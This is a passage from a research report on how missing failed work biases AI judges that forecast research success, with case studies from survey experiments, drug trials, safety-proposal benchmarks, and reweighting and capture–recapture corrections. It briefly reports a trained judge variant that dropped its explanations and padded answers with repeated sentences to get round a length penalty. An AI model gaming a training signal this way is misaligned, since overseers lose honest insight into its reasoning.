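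A third piece of information can sometimes make the comparison valid. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) gives conditions under which an odds ratio is correct once researchers compare only cases that are alike in some other respect. For example, famous authors' posts might enter the corpus more often because they spend longer on a site's front page. A collector who knew how long each post had been there could compare posts with equal exposure. This works only if fame has no other effect on inclusion.

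Tests for superficial preferences are worth running because they show what a judge relies on, but they can't show how missing work has affected what it learned. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* added the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and its judge's accuracy held up. It also tested 289 features, proposed by a language model, that the judge might be relying on. For 34 of them, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the feature pointed to the wrong idea. One of the 34 was how specialised an idea was for a particular task. But the test pairs all came from published papers, so they can't show whether specialised ideas also do better among unpublished projects.

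### Proposals written by AI

Laboratories increasingly want to judge proposals written by AI systems. Another objection is that even a complete record of human research would give the wrong base rate for these proposals, because they come from a different population.

The best evidence for this comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which 43 researchers each carried out one research idea. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All were about language models, and six concerned safety. Participants chose a topic, but the team assigned the idea at random so that they couldn't pick out the promising ones. Participants worked for 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing who had come up with the idea.

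Before anyone had tried the ideas, experts rated the AI's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. With so few projects, the final difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse, but it does show that their scores fell much more. A judge that had learned from human proposals how much to trust a promising idea would have trusted the AI's ideas too much.

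Even this careful experiment lost some projects. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. But one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, so the results leave out that kind of failure.

The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the best method its research agents had found for reducing common alignment failures outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the agents could test their methods and the best one had been selected through competition. An average AI proposal might still be poor. But the base rate for AI proposals probably changes with each new model, so any measurement of it will soon be outdated.

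How much a judge can carry over from human research to AI proposals depends on why a feature predicts success. Suppose half of human proposals include a detailed experimental plan, and that those with a plan succeed 40% of the time and those without one 10%. The overall success rate is then 25%. Suppose also that an AI includes a detailed plan in 90% of its proposals. If a plan predicts success as well for the AI as it does for humans, 37% of the AI's proposals will succeed, and developers can calculate this before seeing any results.

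But when people write proposals, a detailed plan may predict success mainly because it shows that the author has thought hard about the problem. A language model can write a detailed plan for almost anything. Its proposals with detailed plans might succeed only 10% of the time, and the judge would still give them a 40% chance.

Knowledge about methods and problems should therefore carry over best to AI proposals. If a simple classifier detects harmful requests better than a complicated one, it does so no matter who proposes it. Signs of an author's skill or effort are much less likely to carry over, and a judge needs new outcomes from AI proposals to estimate the base rate.

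A judge seems to keep some of its skill when the population changes. About half of the unpublished ideas on which *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested its judge came from an AI, though the paper gives no separate accuracy for them. The larger test in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* is less encouraging. Its judge beat GPT-5 by 77% to 61% in language processing, the field it had trained on, but both scored about 46% on recent benchmarks from other fields.

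The TASTE benchmark is closer to what an alignment laboratory needs, because it uses safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced safety researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers on its 92 pairs 77% of the time, while leading models ranged from about 41%, no better than chance, to 60%. But those answers are researchers' preferences, and nobody had carried out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that the scores ideas received before and after execution were mostly only weakly related. The AI's ideas that experts had found more exciting beforehand even tended to be less exciting after someone had tried them.

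### When the judge decides which projects run

Once a judge is in use, it also changes the evidence that later judges learn from. If a laboratory runs only the proposals its judge recommends, it never finds out how the others would have turned out.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) reports the same problem from D'Amour's work helping a company automate small loans. If a human officer had granted a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid it. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have granted, the company had no repayment record to check.

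Selective labels make excessive pessimism much harder to correct than excessive optimism. Suppose that 40% of a laboratory's proposals would succeed, in both engineering and theory. Its judge estimates the chances at 50% for engineering and 20% for theory, and the laboratory funds anything above 30%. After 100 engineering projects, about 40 will have succeeded, and the judge's developers can lower its estimate. The laboratory never funds any theory, so the developers get no results showing that the 20% estimate is too low.

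Retraining can strengthen a judge's bias. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to research. In the adapted version, every proposal would succeed, but only one in ten is conventional. The judge is a simple model with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours conventional proposals, and the laboratory rejects any proposal with a negative score. With full information, the best setting would be zero, which treats all proposals alike. But if the setting starts even slightly in favour of conventional work, the laboratory funds only the conventional tenth. Those proposals all succeed, so retraining strengthens the preference as far as the model allows. The judge has a perfect record on the proposals it accepted, even though it rejects nine-tenths of the good ones.

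This happens even though the proposals never change. It depends on retraining only on accepted projects and on using a model too crude to treat unconventional work as unknown. A better judge might remain uncertain about such work, but the laboratory would still have no results to learn from.

Developers can't check for this problem by looking at how funded projects turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that testing lending models on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of the models' accuracy on all applicants. A research judge's record on funded projects could be just as misleading.

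The loop is weaker if other people run the projects that one laboratory rejects and publish the results. This often happens now because alignment research has many funders and researchers with different tastes. It would happen less if they all relied on the same few models to judge proposals, since a proposal that one judge rejected would probably do badly everywhere.

Researchers will also adapt to whatever judges reward. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that any measurable sign of quality becomes a target and draws effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as better theory. She points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred one it replaced. A judge that screened for accuracy would have rejected it, and astronomers who wanted funding would have learned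 to propose something else.

Standard corrections for missing data often can't repair a record shaped by a judge's own decisions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that these corrections can fail even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. The corrections typically give extra weight to the few recorded cases of an under-represented kind, so they have nothing to weight if a laboratory has never funded a certain kind of project.

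## Measured gaps in other sciences and tests of research judges

Measuring how much a record overrepresents successes requires a second list that includes the failures. Alignment research has no such list, but a few other fields do because a funder or regulator tracked every study from the start.

### Survey experiments

In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits used the records of TESS (Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences) to report what happened to 221 survey experiments. TESS is an American programme that runs such experiments for researchers for free. If a proposal passes peer review, TESS puts the questions to a representative sample of American adults. The three researchers called a result strong if it supported all or most of the hypotheses being tested, null if it supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

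About 60% of the experiments with strong results had appeared in print, compared with about 20% of those with null results, a selection ratio of 3. Most of the loss happened before any journal was involved, because researchers had written up about 95% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones, a ratio of 2.7. Of the experiments they wrote up, about 63% of the strong ones and 57% of the null ones reached print, a ratio of 1.1. Journals may select more strongly against null results than this ratio suggests, because researchers probably wrote up the null results they thought had the best chance of publication. Still, a collector who gathered unpublished manuscripts as well as papers would have recovered little of what was missing.

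The team also asked researchers with null results what had happened, and 26 gave detailed answers. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish a null result, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other work. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, so a corpus would record their projects as successes.

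### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, including the bad ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
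|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, a selection ratio of 2.5. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. Missing trials account for less than half of the difference. By the FDA's verdicts, 37 of the 51 published trials were positive, or 73%. Omission therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the 11 failures published as successes raised it to 94%. Omission multiplied the apparent odds of success by 2.5, and misreporting multiplied them by another 6. A collector who found all 23 unpublished trials but believed the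 published papers would still have counted 49 successes in 74 trials, or 66%.

Publication bias can also change over time. When Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, they found that 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials had been published as failures, compared with 3 of 36 in their earlier analysis.

### Registered reports

Psychology has no complete list of studies, but registered reports escape much of the publication filter because a journal reviews the question and method and agrees to publish before anyone has seen a result. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

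If 44% were the true success rate for all of psychology, the ordinary papers would imply a ratio of about 31, ten times the figure for TESS and too high to measure omission alone. A selection ratio of 3 would make a true rate of 44% look like 70%, so the rest of the rise to 96% would need another cause. In ordinary papers, researchers can try several analyses until one gives a positive result, or choose their hypothesis after seeing the data. A registered report makes both much harder. The two groups also tested different kinds of hypotheses. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding. Half of the registered reports that weren't replications found support for their first hypothesis.

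Machine learning has a similar problem with labels. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) recounts that 93% of the papers claimed to beat standard methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when the new method loses. They had no list of the unpublished losses and so couldn't count them, but their review does show that many of the published successes weren't really successes. A judge trained on those papers would have learned from wrong labels on projects that were in the corpus.

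### Why alignment research may differ

With a selection ratio of 3, a true success rate of 20% looks like 43%. There are good reasons not to assume a similar ratio for alignment, even though fields as different as survey research and drug testing had ratios of 3 and 2.5.

Both counts began late in a project. A TESS experiment had already passed peer review, and the researchers received its data even if they had lost interest. An antidepressant trial is too expensive to start on a whim. Many alignment projects are a few weeks' work for one person, who can stop as soon as the first results disappoint. If successful projects were also twice as likely to reach a finished experiment, a ratio of 3 would become 6, and a success rate of 20% would look like 60%.

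Other differences lower the ratio. A drug company has to publicise a successful trial to persuade doctors to prescribe the drug, but an AI company can use a successful training method without telling anyone how it works. If enough companies did that, the ratio could be below 1. Failures also take less work to publish in alignment than in social science. Most of the TESS researchers who gave up did so because a null result wasn't worth the trouble of a journal article, whereas an alignment researcher can post one on a forum in an afternoon. Google DeepMind's team did roughly this with its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.

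"Success" also has a narrower meaning in these studies. A survey experiment or a drug trial tests a stated hypothesis and gets an answer. Many alignment projects end without an answer, so nobody could count them as successes or failures. The figures of 2.5 and 3 are good evidence that a serious field can lose most of its failures from the record, but they are little better than guesses as estimates for alignment.

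### A judge tested on unpublished ideas

The best way to find out how missing work affects a research judge would be to train the same judge twice, once on everything a field had tried and once on only the published part. Existing tests are less direct. Some, such as those of Scientific Judge and HindSight, use labels that depend on how much attention a paper received. Others use experimental results, which are closer to what a laboratory wants to know.

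*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* has the most informative comparison, because the team tested its judge on both published and unpublished ideas. Training raised the judge's accuracy on 1,585 published pairs from about 51% to 77%, but the trained judge's accuracy on the 33 unpublished pairs was only 63.6%.

A 13-point drop is about what one might expect if the judge had learned patterns that hold only for ideas good enough to publish, but it could easily have another cause.

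One explanation is chance, since there were so few unpublished pairs. Another is the subject, because the published set covered language, vision and robotics, while every unpublished idea was about prompting (finding better ways to word a request to a language model). The team also compared its judge with human experts on 45 published pairs about language models. The judge's accuracy on those pairs was 64.4%, almost the same as on the unpublished ideas. The team describes the 45 pairs as challenging, so they may not be typical, but they show that the judge could do just as badly on published ideas.

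A second judge, from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had a similar problem. It scored 77.1% on its own test pairs, which came from public leaderboards, but 63.4% on pairs that the first team had collected from conference papers. Both collections consist of published work, so a drop of about 14 points doesn't prove that unpublished ideas are different.

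A convincing test would need many more projects. A team would need about 150 unpublished pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 77% to 67%. The unpublished ideas took an average of 103 hours each to carry out, so this would take more than 15,000 hours, or nearly eight years of work for one person. The pairs would also have to match the published ones in subject and difficulty.

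The human experts did worse than the judge on the 45 language pairs. The team recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, reached only 60% overall. Experts have seen plenty of failures that never reached print, at least their own, but that experience may not help much with other people's ideas, or nine minutes per pair may have been too short to use it. A sample of 45 pairs is too small to put much weight on either explanation.

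A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads about an idea. In an experiment on 600 pairs, the team let the untrained model look up earlier papers. When it saw only their abstracts, its accuracy fell from 42% to 38.8%, and it favoured older ideas. When it saw summaries of the full papers, its accuracy rose to 53%, and it favoured older ideas less. The most likely explanation is that abstracts describe a method's successes, while its weaknesses appear later in the paper, so a model that reads only abstracts sees many favourable accounts of an older method and none of a new idea.

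### Leaderboards and newer ideas

The leaderboard study has 11,488 pairs, far more than most studies, but its main result is less of a forecast than it sounds. The team split the ideas on each leaderboard at random within periods of about a year, then trained on some and tested on the rest. The training ideas therefore came from the same leaderboards and years as the test ideas. A laboratory judging next year's proposals won't have any of next year's results to train on.

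The team sorted its pairs by how far apart the two results were. The trained judge got 71% right when the gap was small and about 85% when it was medium or large. GPT-5, which had no special training, got 62% right on the small gaps and 56% on the large ones. Only 91 pairs had large gaps, so the drop may be due to chance, but a model that can tell which ideas work should do better on large gaps.

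The trained judges were also biased towards newer ideas on those 91 pairs. This makes sense if a very large gap on a leaderboard usually separates an early entry from a late one, because always picking the newer idea would then work well on these pairs. That rule would not help a laboratory choose between two proposals that arrived on the same day, so accuracy on old leaderboards could overstate how much such a judge would help. Developers should report how well the rule would have done on the same test.

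Reading a judge's explanations may not reveal the bias. The only trained variant that avoided the bias stopped giving any reasons partway through training, and when the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each choice.

### Preferences between safety proposals

Of these tests, TASTE is the only one devoted to AI safety. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 draft proposals for each of a set of research questions, then narrowed these to 135 proposals for 45 questions through rounds of automated and human selection. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, working alone at first. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

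Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In 17% of the disagreements that the team analysed, one of the two had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers made different scientific predictions, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty or feasibility.

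The team therefore kept only the clearest judgements. One researcher had to report strong confidence in the scores for both proposals after discussion, and the scores had to differ by at least two points. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but of 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question, only 65 passed the first filter and 19 passed both. Most of the final 92 pairs match proposals written for different questions.

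On these clear cases, experts agree with TASTE's answers an estimated 77% of the time. (Baig and colleagues get 83% with a stricter method that works for only 50 of the pairs.) A future model that matched the experts would be good at spotting what a confident researcher sees as a large difference in quality. It might have no skill at choosing between two decent proposals that divide the experts, which is probably where a laboratory would most like help.

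The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right overall. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs from the same question. The team found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Examples of past preferences helped some models but not others, and a few models used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

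TASTE avoids one kind of survivorship bias because nobody had carried out the proposals, so none could drop out for failing. For the same reason, it can't show whether missing work has biased a model. The researchers who supplied the answers learned from the same public record as the models. If an approach has failed many times in private, the researchers and the model may both overrate it, and TASTE would then score the model as correct.

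### Whether models are too optimistic about research

A language model may be too optimistic about research even before anyone trains it as a judge. Chauhan blames this optimism on the shortage of null results in the literature and argues that systems that automate science make the problem worse. The argument is plausible, but Chauhan's numbers don't establish it.

Chauhan's "null result gap" counts only published hypotheses, so it misses the bias from unpublished ones. Among published antidepressant trials, 94% looked positive but only 73% were positive by the FDA's verdict, a gap of a little over 21 points. Only 51% of all the trials, published or not, were positive, so the journals overstated the share of positive trials by about 43 points. The null result gap captures only half of that, and the unpublished trials account for the rest.

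Chauhan also multiplies three numbers to show how an automated system could amplify the gap: 1.4 for finding papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for reviewing the result. The product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose these as cautious round figures, guided by other studies, and says they aren't measurements of any real system. More importantly, the definition requires each number to be at least 1, so the product can never show a system correcting the bias. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications might well correct it.

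Chauhan also collects more direct evidence. In a 2025 study, researchers asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. In 6,510 reports, it never mentioned the retractions or concerns. Adding failures to the public record won't help much if a judge doesn't connect them with the work it is assessing.

Two experiments from late 2026 found that models greatly overestimated how well their own research would go. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's forecasts with its results on 87 mathematical conjectures. The model's forecasts averaged a 62% chance of success, but it solved only nine conjectures (10%), so the forecasts were a very poor guide to whether any of the problems was worth trying. They were still a fair guide to which problem to try first, because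 a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to predict financial returns in simulated data and estimated the chance that each model would beat a simple historical average. When agents based on Claude Opus concluded that they had found something, they put the chance at 59% on average but were right 41% of the time. The worst agents, based on a much smaller language model, put it at 54% and were right 8% of the time.

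Both results cover only forecasts of 50% or more. A forecaster that is right on average can look overoptimistic on its most optimistic forecasts, since some of those are high by mistake. This could explain part of the excess, but hardly a difference between 62% and 10%. A bigger limitation is that the models were judging their own work. People are often more realistic about other people's projects than about their own, and models may be too.

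*OptimismBench* (2026) tests judgements about events in general. It asks a model separately for the chance that something will succeed and the chance that it will fail, which exposes any consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. Of 16 models, 14 were optimistic, and the two exceptions, both frontier models from Anthropic, were pessimistic. The training that companies give a model after it has learned to predict text reduced the bias in Qwen models and increased optimism in Llama models. This later training seems to matter at least as much as an overly positive scientific literature. If the literature were the main cause, models from different companies should all be biased in the same direction, because they were presumably trained on much the same papers.

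### Forecasts that were too low

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found models that were too pessimistic. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model estimates the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one type of cancer cell. The model is given up to 16 related results but not the experiment that settles the question. The hypotheses concern the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

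GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could distinguish likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but the probabilities they gave were much too low. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a true hypothesis counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

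This is weaker evidence against inherited optimism than it looks, because the team deliberately made half of the hypotheses true. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 9.7% of the cancer-gene measurements were positive. Going from 9% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 10, so a model with perfectly calibrated forecasts for the original data would give odds about ten times too low on the benchmark. The exact factor is uncertain because the team also excluded some kinds of genes, but the direction is clear. Balancing a test set selects on outcomes, which can make a realistic judge look too pessimistic.

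The third area provides a test of this explanation. The team drew its genetic links from a catalogue of published associations, which contains many positive results and few negative ones. If models had learned each area's usual success rate, their forecasts should be less pessimistic there. Claude Opus 5's average calibration error was over 0.3 in each of the first two areas and only 0.08 in the third. GPT-5.6 Sol's error also fell, from 0.33 and 0.27 to 0.18. These results fit the explanation well, but it can't be complete, because when the team told the models to start from a probability of 50%, their calibration improved only modestly and they became worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

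Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model on the benchmark, which largely fixed its calibration. They then trained versions on two of the benchmark's three areas and tested each on the third. These versions kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in telling hypotheses apart. The team suggests that calibration may have carried over because all three areas had the same success rate by design. A judge trained on a balanced set of alignment projects could pass a balanced test for the same reason and still be badly wrong about the proposals a laboratory receives.

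EDB-Bio's hypotheses are also much smaller in scope than research projects. A model can correctly predict that most drugs don't affect most genes and still predict that most new alignment methods work. These tests show that models make large errors in both directions, depending on the task and their training. None of the tests isolates the effect of failures missing from the literature.

### The clinical-trial test

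Lee proposes an experiment that would come closer. A researcher would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give a language model only what was known at the start, such as the drug, disease and design, and ask it to estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee predicts that models will overestimate the chances of trials that went on to fail. Lee doesn't run the experiment in the paper, and nobody seems to have run it in that form since.

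One of the plan's main measures, how often a model ranks a successful trial above a failed one, can't detect optimism, because the ranking would be the same if every forecast were 20 points too high. The researcher should compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded. Looking only at the failed trials isn't enough, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes gives a high probability of success to a trial that fails. A model may also have memorized the result of an old trial, which would make it look better calibrated than it is.

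Even a clear finding that models are optimistic wouldn't show that the literature caused it. Lee suggests comparing branches of medicine, since some publish their failures more fully than others and trial registries make it possible to estimate by how much. If models were most optimistic about the branches that leave the most failures unpublished, publication bias would be a much more convincing explanation.

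The closest match to Lee's test is *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a public contest to predict the results of drug trials. Entrants make their predictions before anyone has reported the results, so they can't rely on memory. The first two test sets have 605 and 857 questions, most of which ask whether a treatment will do significantly better than the alternative. Simple statistical models did about as well as language models and sometimes better.

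Trials with no public results were hard to identify. Wang and colleagues ran an automated search of registries, journals, news stories and company accounts, then had people check 50 of the trials by hand, which took two to four hours per trial. The checks confirmed that 49 had no public results. For the other, they found a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster that seemed to show some of the results.

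The contest ranks entrants by their predictions, but an entrant can rank well without giving honest probabilities. It also drops every trial that has no usable public results by the end of a three-month window. If companies report failures more slowly than successes, or never report them, the remaining trials will have a higher success rate than trials in general. A model that overestimates how often drug trials succeed could then look well calibrated on the trials the contest scores.

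## Correcting for missing work by reweighting and bounds

Developers who already have a corpus can try to correct for the projects it lacks. Every correction depends on an assumption about those projects, and a wrong assumption can leave a judge worse off than no correction.

### Inverse probability weighting

If a project had a one in five chance of entering the corpus, it can stand for five projects like it. Inverse probability weighting therefore gives it a weight of 5. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952. To estimate a total for the whole population, such as the number of failures, add up over the projects in the corpus

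T = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if project i counts towards the total and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability.

In the earlier example of 100 projects, the corpus held 16 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures. Weighting each success by 1.25 (1/0.8) and each failure by 5 (1/0.2) restores the true numbers. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) includes a proof that estimates weighted this way are right on average.

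The estimate from any single corpus can still be far from the true number. If each project enters independently, the variance of the estimated number of failures is the sum of (1 − π)/π over the 80 failures, which is 320. The standard deviation is about 18, so an estimate of 62 or 98 failures would be unremarkable. If failures had an inclusion probability of only 0.02, the standard deviation would be 63, and one corpus in five would contain no failures to reweight.

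*Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) proposes limiting very large weights by raising every inclusion probability below some threshold to that threshold. This makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a threshold of 0.1, each of those rare failures would get a weight of 10 instead of 50, and the estimate would average 16 failures instead of 80. That may be a good trade-off in a survey where only a few people are hard to reach, but it is a bad one if most failed projects are hard to find.

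Weighting can't restore work that had no chance of entering the corpus. If another 100 projects had run in secret and failed, the weights above would still give 20 successes and 80 failures.

Reweighting is hard in alignment mainly because nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. A survey statistician chooses them in advance, whereas a collector of past research has to estimate them afterwards. The collector needs only their ratio to get a success rate, since weights of 1 and 4 give the same 20%. But even the ratio depends on projects the collector hasn't seen.

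A common approach is to estimate each project's chance of inclusion from visible features, such as its topic or its author's employer. This works if data are "missing at random", meaning that among projects with the same features, the outcome doesn't affect inclusion. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that election pollsters make the same assumption when they weight the few people who answer. Some statisticians argue that adding features makes the assumption more believable. Dominitz and Manski reply that there is no general reason for this, and that adding a feature can even make a true assumption false. The assumption looks weak in alignment because researchers often decide whether to write up a project after seeing how it went.

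### Prior correction

A developer can also leave the corpus alone and correct the judge's answers. Selection multiplies the odds of success by the selection ratio, so prior correction divides by it:

corrected odds = judge's odds ÷ selection ratio.

If a judge gives a proposal an 80% chance, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by a selection ratio of 4 gives corrected odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

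The political scientists King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, applied this to logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the logarithm of the odds. As the lecture notes *Rare Events* set out, the correction subtracts

ln[(1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]

from every prediction, where ȳ is the success rate in the sample and τ is the true one. The expression in square brackets equals the selection ratio. A developer who knew the true success rate from some other source could therefore correct the judge without knowing any inclusion probabilities.

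The correction requires successes in the corpus to have the same mix of features as successes in the target population, and the same must hold for failures. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states this as the defining condition of "label shift", where only the frequency of each outcome changes. Missing failures must therefore resemble the failures in the corpus, which is doubtful if the recorded ones are mostly famous collapses.

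Suppose the selection ratio is 2 for engineering projects and 8 for theory, and the judge gives one proposal of each kind an 80% chance of success. Dividing the odds by each kind's own ratio gives the correct figures, 67% for engineering and 33% for theory. Dividing both odds by an overall ratio of 4 gives 50% for each, which hides the engineering proposal's better chance of success.

The judge must also be well calibrated on the corpus before correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size through the correction, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, if a judge gives some proposals a 95% chance of success when the rate for such proposals in the corpus is 80%, its estimate is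 15 points too high. Dividing the odds by 4 lowers the estimate to 83% when it should be 50%, so the error grows to 33 points. Calibration matters especially for a judge built from a language model, which may never have fully learned the corpus's success rate. Dividing by the full selection ratio would then correct for more bias than the judge has.

Developers can sometimes estimate the true base rate from new proposals whose outcomes they don't know. Suppose a judge approves 80% of the successes in its corpus and 30% of the failures. If it approves 40% of the proposals that arrive next year, and p is the share of those that would succeed, then

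0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4,

which gives p = 20%. This relies on the same condition about features, and proposals written by AI could easily break it. If an AI's weak proposals won approval half the time instead of 30% of the time, the judge would approve 56% of a batch in which only 20% would succeed. The developer would then put the base rate at 52%.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates how many projects are missing from how much two lists overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. The usual formula goes back to C. G. J. Petersen's work on plaice in 1896. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m, the estimated total is

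N = n₁ × n₂/m.

Suppose one list has 300 alignment projects, another has 200, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 30% of the projects on the second. If it also contains 30% of all projects, there are 1,000 in total. The two lists together name 440, so 560 are on neither. Chance alone could easily make the estimated total 180 too high or too low.

Petersen's formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a project more likely to be on the other. If both lists tend to include the same famous work, they aren't independent. In the following example, the true number of projects is 1,000, and the lists are independent within each group.

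| Group | Projects | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous | 200 | 140 | 120 | 84 |
| Obscure | 800 | 160 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The formula gives a total of 600, which is too low because the famous projects inflate the overlap. The collector would think that 200 projects were on neither list, when 600 were. Lists that cover different parts of the field, such as one of conference papers and one of forum posts, overlap too little and make the total too high.

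Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct 200 and 800. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) relies on a similar condition, that the two lists need to be independent only among cases that are alike in other respects. To use this method, a collector has to know which respects matter and be able to measure them, which is hard to do for fame when nobody noticed a project.

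The data can't reveal whether the condition holds. In the example with 60 shared projects, 240 are only on the first list and 140 only on the second. The number on neither is

φ × 240 × 140/60 = 560φ,

where φ is the odds ratio between the lists. It is 1 if they are independent and higher if they favour the same work. If φ is 3, there are 1,680 missing projects instead of 560, and the collector's two lists would look exactly the same. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, who apply the method to civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, make this point generally. Models that fit the lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and more lists don't remove the need for an assumption that nobody can test. Their advice is to give no estimate if no assumption suits the data.

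Medical researchers use capture–recapture to estimate how many papers a literature search has missed, and their estimates depend on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two such searches. A hand-selected model estimated 82 missing articles in one search and 140 in the other, while an automated method estimated 127 and 188.

Capture–recapture can't reliably estimate how many items are missing when the lists it compares were copied from one another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines records of 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents but gives no such estimate. The two worldwide compilations that could have served as independent lists are among its sources. Collections of alignment research also tend to start from earlier reading lists, so a collector would have to trace where each entry came from before comparing collections.

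For a judge, the outcomes of the missing projects matter more than their number. A collector could learn something about those by applying the formula to successes and failures separately. Suppose the lists of 300 and 200 divide as follows:

- 120 and 100 successes, with 48 on both lists, which implies 250 successes in all.
- 180 and 100 failures, with 12 on both lists, which implies 1,500 failures in all.

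The lists together contain 69% of the successes and 18% of the failures, a selection ratio of almost 4. The estimated success rate falls from 39% among listed projects to 14% overall. However, the estimated total of 1,500 failures depends on 12 matches between lists, and six more matches would cut it to 1,000.

This estimate doesn't count secret work. A project that could never appear on either list doesn't affect the overlap between them, so the estimate would be the same whether companies had hidden ten such projects or 10,000.

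### Selection models

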